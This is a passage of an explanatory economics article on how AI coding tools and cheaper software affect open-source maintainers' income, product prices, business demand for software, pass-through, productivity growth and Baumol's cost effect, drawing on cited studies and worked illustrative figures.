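In the second case, AI cuts the cost of development by only about 12%, far too little to make up for a 70% loss of income. For as many developers to start packages as before, the reward per user could fall by no more than 11%, so an agent's user would have to bring a maintainer at least 84% of the reward that a direct user does. Koren and colleagues suggest that AI companies pay maintainers according to use, as music streaming services pay musicians, and note that the companies already record which packages their agents load.

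The size of the predicted collapse depends on assumptions that are hard to check. Koren and colleagues took their estimate of how easily users swap one package for another from a study of video games. In the model, maintainers' income also comes entirely from direct users, but organisations contribute an estimated $7.7 billion a year to open-source software, mostly as their employees' time. A package that a large company pays its staff to maintain would lose little if agents replaced visitors.

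So far, open-source software has become more plentiful. Malo and colleagues report that the number of new packages each month on crates.io, the public package library for the Rust programming language, grew by about 19% a year between ChatGPT's release and early 2025, and by 123% a year after coding agents arrived. This looks more like the model's first case than its second. But the count includes packages that nobody uses, and maintainers' income may fall for some time before they give up.

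## How does cheaper software lower the prices of other products?

Banks, carmakers and supermarkets all pay for software, and their customers cover that expense in the prices of loans, cars and groceries. Economists call the demand for such an input derived demand, because a carmaker wants design software only because it wants to sell cars. Cheaper software can lower the prices of these products in three ways: the business may pay less for the software it buys, pay less to write its own, or use more software in place of other things it pays for.

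### Buying, building and replacing

A business that buys its software gains only if the supplier charges less. Suppose developers make up a quarter of a vendor's costs and AI halves that part. The vendor's costs then fall by 12.5%. If the vendor passes on half of this saving, its fee falls by about 6%, and a bank that spends 5% of its budget on such software saves about 0.3% of its total costs.

A business that develops its own software gets the savings directly rather than through a supplier. If the same bank spent the 5% on its own development and AI halved the whole expense, its costs would fall by 2.5%. According to McKinsey's *Managing bank IT spending*, banks do a growing share of development themselves because applications have become vital to their strategy.

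Software can also reduce other expenses, such as clerks' work and spoiled stock. If a program would save the grocery chain $1.5 million a year in wasted food, it isn't worth having at $2 million a year, but at $1 million it adds $500,000 to profit. The gain from a newly worthwhile program can't exceed the fall in its cost, here $1 million, because a program that saved more than $2 million would already have been worth having. A large effect on prices therefore requires either many such programs or a very large fall in cost.

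These savings also tend to require changes in how people work. Vernon, in *Software's Impact on Productivity*, compares software to a management technique and gives the example of the Pullman railcar factory. In 1916 the factory depended on a brass workshop where staff from other departments kept interrupting to chase their parts. Pullman made every department order on detailed forms, and the workshop's administrative staff grew from seven managers to 47 clerks who planned production. Each railcar became cheaper by many times the cost of the extra staff, because a shortage of brass parts had been delaying the whole plant. Standard software often speeds up departments that weren't delaying others, such as accounting, and the company then saves money only if it cuts staff there.

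### Software's share of the cost

For cheaper software itself, a simple rule gives the size of the effect:

fall in product cost = software's share of cost × fall in software cost

Suppose a car costs $30,000 to make and sell, including an ordinary profit, and $1,500 of that (5%) pays for software. If the cost of the software halves, the carmaker saves $750, or 2.5% of the total. If pass-through, the share of the saving that reaches the buyer, is 80%, the price falls by $600, or 2%.

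Measured shares are often smaller than 5%. *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) gives the share of revenue that pays for software capital, the programs that national accounts treat as long-lasting assets. Surveys of companies cover all IT spending, including equipment and support staff. Avasant's *IT Spending and Staffing Benchmarks 2025/2026* (2025) reports the median of more than 300 organisations, and Flexera surveyed about 300 companies in 2020. The figure for banks comes from Gartner's *Peer Priorities for Software Engineering in Banking* (2024). The last two columns are illustrative and assume that the whole expense halves and that pass-through is 80%.

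| Whose spending | Measured share of revenue | Fall in product cost | Fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software capital: average private industry, 1997–2023 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Software capital: industries that use AI most, 2022–23 | 3.1% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Software capital: other industries, 2022–23 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| All IT: median organisation, 2025 | 2.9% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| All IT: industrial products, 2020 | 4.1% | 2.1% | 1.6% |
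| All IT: healthcare, 2020 | 5.0% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| All IT: banking, 2024 | 8.1% | 4.1% | 3.2% |

The software capital rows are too low because they leave out some software spending. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) points out that national accounts record most cloud and AI subscriptions as everyday purchases, not as capital. Software written during research and development, such as a car's control system, counts as R&D instead. The *Supplemental Appendix to AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) estimates that industries outside software production spent about $125 billion on such software in 2022, or at least a quarter of their R&D. Adding a quarter of R&D to the third row would raise it from 1.0% to about 1.7%.

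The figures in the IT rows are too high, because coding tools don't make laptops or network cables cheaper. Staff account for 30.8% of the average IT budget in Avasant's survey, so halving the cost of all IT staff would save the median organisation about 0.4% of its revenue. For most products, the direct effect of cheaper software is therefore likely to be a one-off price fall of 2% or less.

### Why the rule fails for large changes

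Economists use the same multiplication for whole economies. Charles Hulten proved in 1978 that, when competitive markets allocate resources efficiently, a small productivity gain in one industry raises total output by that percentage gain times the industry's sales as a share of GDP. If an industry's sales equal 5% of GDP and it becomes 2% more productive, GDP rises by 0.1%. The formula uses sales rather than value added because a more productive industry also gets more out of the materials and services it buys. Economists can therefore calculate the effect on GDP without tracing how a saving passes from one industry to the next.

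BEA (2026) applies these weights in the industry accounts it compiles with BLS. Makers of computers and electronics produced only about 1.5% of value added between 1997 and 2024, but their productivity rose so fast that they accounted for over a quarter of the economy's growth in total factor productivity (the newer name for multifactor productivity).

Researchers often forecast AI's effect with the same kind of multiplication. *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecast in which AI affects 30% of tasks, companies profitably automate 20% of those, and each automated task costs 30% less. Over ten years, this adds 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.3 ÷ 10, or 0.18 percentage points a year. Other forecasts it cites range from 0.12 to 3.5 points, mostly because researchers disagree about which numbers to multiply.

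The theorem is exact only for small changes, because a large fall in cost also changes the share. Suppose software starts at 5% of a product's cost and its price falls to a fraction p of the old one. If σ is the elasticity of substitution between software and everything else, the product's cost changes by the factor

[(1 − s) + s × p^(1−σ)]^(1/(1−σ))

| Elasticity of substitution σ (illustrative) | Fall in product cost if software costs half as much | Fall in product cost if software costs 90% less | Software's share of cost after the 90% fall |
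|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.9% | 6.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 3.4% | 10.9% | 5% |
| 2 | 4.8% | 31.0% | 34.5% |

The first row shows the simple rule, which counts only the saving on software the company already used. A forecast based on Hulten's theorem would hold software's share at 5% throughout the fall, which gives the row for an elasticity of 1. That forecast overstates the saving when software and other inputs are complements and understates it when they replace each other easily. The error is small when software's price halves, but very large when the price falls by 90%. At an elasticity of 0.5, even free software would lower the product's cost by only about 10%, since the company would still have to pay for steel, shops and staff.

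Bontadini and colleagues used elasticities estimated from past data to simulate a 10% yearly fall in the price of software, computers and communications equipment. Within 30 simulated years, the share of business costs going to these inputs fell to zero and labour's share rose. The researchers warn that AI could change the elasticities if it takes over work that has needed human judgement.

### How much more software would businesses buy?

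The simple rule also helps to answer whether cheaper software raises or lowers what businesses spend on it. The Hicks–Marshall rule gives the price elasticity of derived demand:

elasticity = s × η + (1 − s) × σ

Here s is software's share of the product's cost and η is the price elasticity of demand for the product. When software gets 1% cheaper, a car gets s% cheaper and sales rise by s × η percent, which raises software use by the same percentage. The carmaker also uses more software and less of other inputs in each car, which adds (1 − s) × σ percent. The rule assumes that the car's price equals its cost and that other input prices stay the same.

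With a 5% share, an elasticity of 1.5 for the product and a σ of 0.5, the result is 0.075 + 0.475, or 0.55. The table also shows what this would mean for the agency that earned $100 an hour if all its customers were businesses like this one and every agency doubled its output in the same hours.

| σ (illustrative) | From selling more of the product | From replacing other inputs | Elasticity of demand for software | Agency's money per hour |
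|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.475 | 0.55 | $57 |
| 1 | 0.075 | 0.95 | 1.03 | $102 |
| 2 | 0.075 | 1.9 | 1.98 | $141 |

When software is a small part of a product's cost, demand for the product hardly affects how much software businesses buy. For example, few people would buy a different car because the carmaker's software got cheaper. Even if η were 10, meaning buyers were very sensitive to price, the elasticity of demand for software would be only 0.98 with σ at 0.5. Business demand is elastic only if σ is close to 1 or higher, so it depends on how much other work software can take over. Halving software's price would nearly double what businesses spend on it if σ were 2, but would reduce that spending by about 27% if σ were 0.5.

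Estimates of σ differ. Bontadini and colleagues estimated 0.39 between software and all other inputs, using changes in prices and cost shares in nine industries across 12 countries between 1998 and 2019, excluding the information industry. Their results imply that software was about 2% of costs, which gives a demand elasticity of about 0.41 when η is 1.5. They think omitting cloud spending lowers estimates like theirs. Aum and Shin, in *Is Software Eating the World?*, a different paper with the same title, found 1.6 between software and labour at Korean firms, and 0.6 between equipment and labour. If σ were 1.6 between software and all other inputs, business demand would be elastic, at about 1.6.

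The two figures measure slightly different things. A program may easily replace a payroll clerk but not a delivery lorry, so an elasticity for labour alone can be much higher than one for all inputs. Neither estimate covers coding agents or AI systems that do office work. If agents let a bank automate loan paperwork that older programs couldn't handle, σ would rise, and past estimates would understate how much software banks would buy.

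### How much of the saving reaches the buyer?

Nobody appears to have measured pass-through for savings on software, so the 80% used above is an assumption. Theory gives a wide range. In a textbook model, n identical companies each decide how much to sell, demand follows a straight line, and each extra unit costs the same to make. If all of them save the same amount per unit, pass-through is n ÷ (n + 1), which is 50% for a monopoly, 80% for four companies and 91% for ten. If only one of four companies has the cheaper software, the price falls by 20% of that company's saving per unit.

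Market power doesn't always mean low pass-through. A monopoly facing a constant demand elasticity of 2 charges twice its unit cost, so saving $1 per unit lowers the price by $2. Pass-through depends on the shape of the demand curve as well as the number of competitors.

Prices also depend on which kind of cost falls. As with the dental software subscription, a cut in a fixed cost, such as the cost of developing a bank's app, doesn't change the most profitable fee. Customers gain later, if lower fixed costs attract new banks or if competing banks spend the saving on better rates. Software that reduces the bank's cost of making each loan, such as a program that checks an applicant's documents, gives the bank a reason to charge less straight away.

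Regulation can delay price cuts or prevent them. If a regulator sets an electricity network's charges every few years based on its costs, the company can keep any saving until the next review. Rules that limit who may open a bank make it harder for cheaper rivals to enter. In *Why AC is cheap, but AC repair is a luxury*, Danco (2025) expects governments to protect jobs by requiring a person to carry out or sign off certain safety checks. A company would still have to pay that person, however cheap its software became.

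Old systems slow the gains from cheaper software because a new program has to work with many existing ones. McKinsey found that the average bank used 133 applications per billion dollars of revenue in 2013 and 224 in 2022. Companies seem to be trying to modernise. In Avasant's 2025 survey, the share of organisations raising their budgets for upgrading old systems exceeded the share cutting them by 54 percentage points, up from 15 a year earlier. But total IT budgets have grown by about 3% in most of the past ten years. Avasant suggests that IT departments spend what they save on further cost-cutting technology. If so, the first savings don't reach customers.

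New methods can also spread slowly because the companies that use them best have to win customers from less efficient competitors. Vernon notes that Amazon, founded in 1994, still had less than 10% of retail sales in 2020. A shopper who stays with a less efficient store gains only if competition forces that store to cut its prices.

The evidence on actual prices is indirect. Highfill and Samuels compared the 11 private industries that use AI most with the other 50. In 2022 and 2023, prices rose by 2.3% a year in the AI-intensive industries and 5.6% in the others. Prices in the AI-intensive industries had already been rising about one point a year more slowly before 2022, leaving a gap of about 2.3 points a year to explain. Cheaper software can't explain much of it, because even if the cost of software capital had halved in those industries, the simple rule gives a one-time price fall of 1.5%.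 Highfill and Samuels link part of the gap to labour costs, which added less to prices in the AI-intensive industries, and don't claim that AI caused the difference. High inflation in those two years may also have affected the two groups differently, since the AI-intensive industries spend about 4% of their revenue on materials and the others 24%.

In Korea, companies kept some of the saving. Aum and Shin found that as software improved, firms raised their markups, the gap between price and cost. Production also shifted towards firms that used more software and already had higher markups. Rising software use accounted for two-thirds of the fall in labour's share of Korean income between 1990 and 2018, with higher markups contributing as much as the replacement of workers. Prices could still have fallen, but by less than costs.

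### Software and growth outside the software industry

When software lets companies produce more with the same workers, national productivity should rise even if prices adjust slowly. US business labour productivity grew by an average of 2% a year between 2017 and 2024, and software products and software R&D accounted for half of that growth, according to *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026). The paper's supplemental appendix shows how much of this came from companies that use software rather than produce it.

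| Source of growth in output per hour, 2017–24 | Percentage points per year |
|---|---|
| Software industries becoming more productive | 0.35 |
| More software per hour worked in software industries | 0.24 |
| More software per hour worked in all other industries | 0.43 |
| Everything else | 0.98 |
| Total | 2.0 |

Software used outside the software industries therefore supplied about a fifth of the growth, or 0.43 points a year, which adds up to about 3% over seven years. About half of the 0.43 points came from software R&D, such as work on control systems, and about 0.24 points came from ordinary programs.

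This calculation also uses the first-order rule. Bontadini and colleagues multiply software's share of income (6.9%) by the growth in software per hour worked (9.8% a year) to get the 0.67 points from using software. This assumes that software earns its owners exactly what it adds to production. If a bank's new system replaces an old one and adds little, the method overstates the benefit. The estimate would be higher if software prices fell faster than the official index shows.

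BEA's accounts give a smaller figure. Software capital contributed 0.29 of the 2.68 percentage points of annual growth in the whole economy between 2021 and 2024, up from 0.19 of 2.28 points between 1997 and 2021. BEA's figure excludes software R&D and productivity gains at software producers, and it is a share of growth in total output, which includes 1.13 points from extra workers. The two estimates are compatible, but the "half of productivity growth" estimate counts much more than the programs a typical business buys or writes.

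Neither estimate isolates AI's effect. Software's contribution began rising around 2017, years before chatbots and coding agents, and Bontadini and colleagues treat software as a whole as a sign of AI's influence. Axios' *Productivity is booming — but AI may not be the reason* (2026) reports that output per hour rose by 2.5% in a year, compared with a 20-year average of 1.6%, while total factor productivity barely changed. Tedeschi, the economist whose analysis it describes, attributes the extra output to heavier use of existing equipment and buildings. Industries that use a lot of AI have grown faster, but they were already doing so before the pandemic.

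The gains also remain mostly in and around the technology industry. Deloitte finds recent productivity growth mostly in tech-related industries, and Bontadini and colleagues find that digital capital's share of income has risen only modestly elsewhere, though the rise is larger if cloud services are included. Gains can also be smaller where the software industry is smaller and adoption is slower, as in Europe. Bontadini and colleagues estimate that from 2015 to 2019, producing and using software added 0.47 points a year to labour productivity growth in the United States, 0.28 in the United Kingdom and 0.20 in ten EU countries.

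They still expect AI to spread its benefits faster than steam power did. Steam engines took about a century to reach 4% of British GDP, while software production already accounts for about that share in some countries. By the first-order rule, an industry with a larger share adds more to growth for each percentage point of improvement.

### Where the saved money goes

When a product gets cheaper, its buyers spend less on it only if their demand is inelastic. Suppose a household spends $6,000 a year on groceries and prices fall by 2%. With an elasticity of 0.5, the household buys 1% more food and still spends less, leaving about $60 for something else, such as haircuts. If its demand were elastic, it would spend more on groceries and have less for everything else, though it would still be better off. If the supermarket keeps the saving instead of cutting prices, its owners decide where to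 spend or invest it.

Some of the money will go to services that need about as much labour as ever. A string quartet takes as many musicians and as long to perform as it did a century ago, but wages in other jobs have risen with productivity, and musicians will leave if their pay doesn't keep up. Concerts therefore become more expensive compared with factory goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost effect, after William Baumol, who asked in the 1960s why orchestras and theatres kept running short of money.

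In an illustrative economy, people work 20 million hours and buy equal numbers of household goods and haircuts, each taking an hour to produce. Workers then become twice as productive at making goods, and competition for workers raises wages in both industries from $30 to $45 an hour.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one household good | $30 | $22.50 |
| Price of one haircut | $30 | $45 |
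| Goods and haircuts bought (millions of each) | 10 | 13.3 |
| Share of spending that goes on haircuts | 50% | 67% |
| Share of hours spent cutting hair | 50% | 67% |

When productivity doubles in goods, which make up half the economy, but stays the same in haircuts, the dollar price of a haircut rises 50%. People still buy a third more haircuts, because an hour's pay still buys one haircut and now buys two goods instead of one. Two-thirds of the workforce ends up cutting hair, and total output rises by only 33%. Further gains in making goods would add less and less, because each haircut would still take as much labor, just as a car with free software would still have other costs.

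Danco applies Baumol's argument to the AI boom. Technicians who can earn $150 an hour installing cooling in data centres won't repair a home air conditioner for less. Households therefore pay more for the same repair, which they can afford if the boom has made them richer. Danco expects people to buy more of some services that AI makes cheaper, possibly including legal advice, and to pay much more for other services, such as dog walking.

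Cheaper software alone would have a much weaker effect. If it lowered the price of banking by 3% and hairdressers' pay stayed the same, a haircut would cost about 3% more relative to banking but the same in dollars. Its dollar price would rise only if wages did, which requires the industries that gain from software to compete for workers, as data centres do for technicians. If business demand for software is as inelastic as estimated (0.39), software companies would need fewer developers, and the developers looking for work elsewhere would hold wages down.
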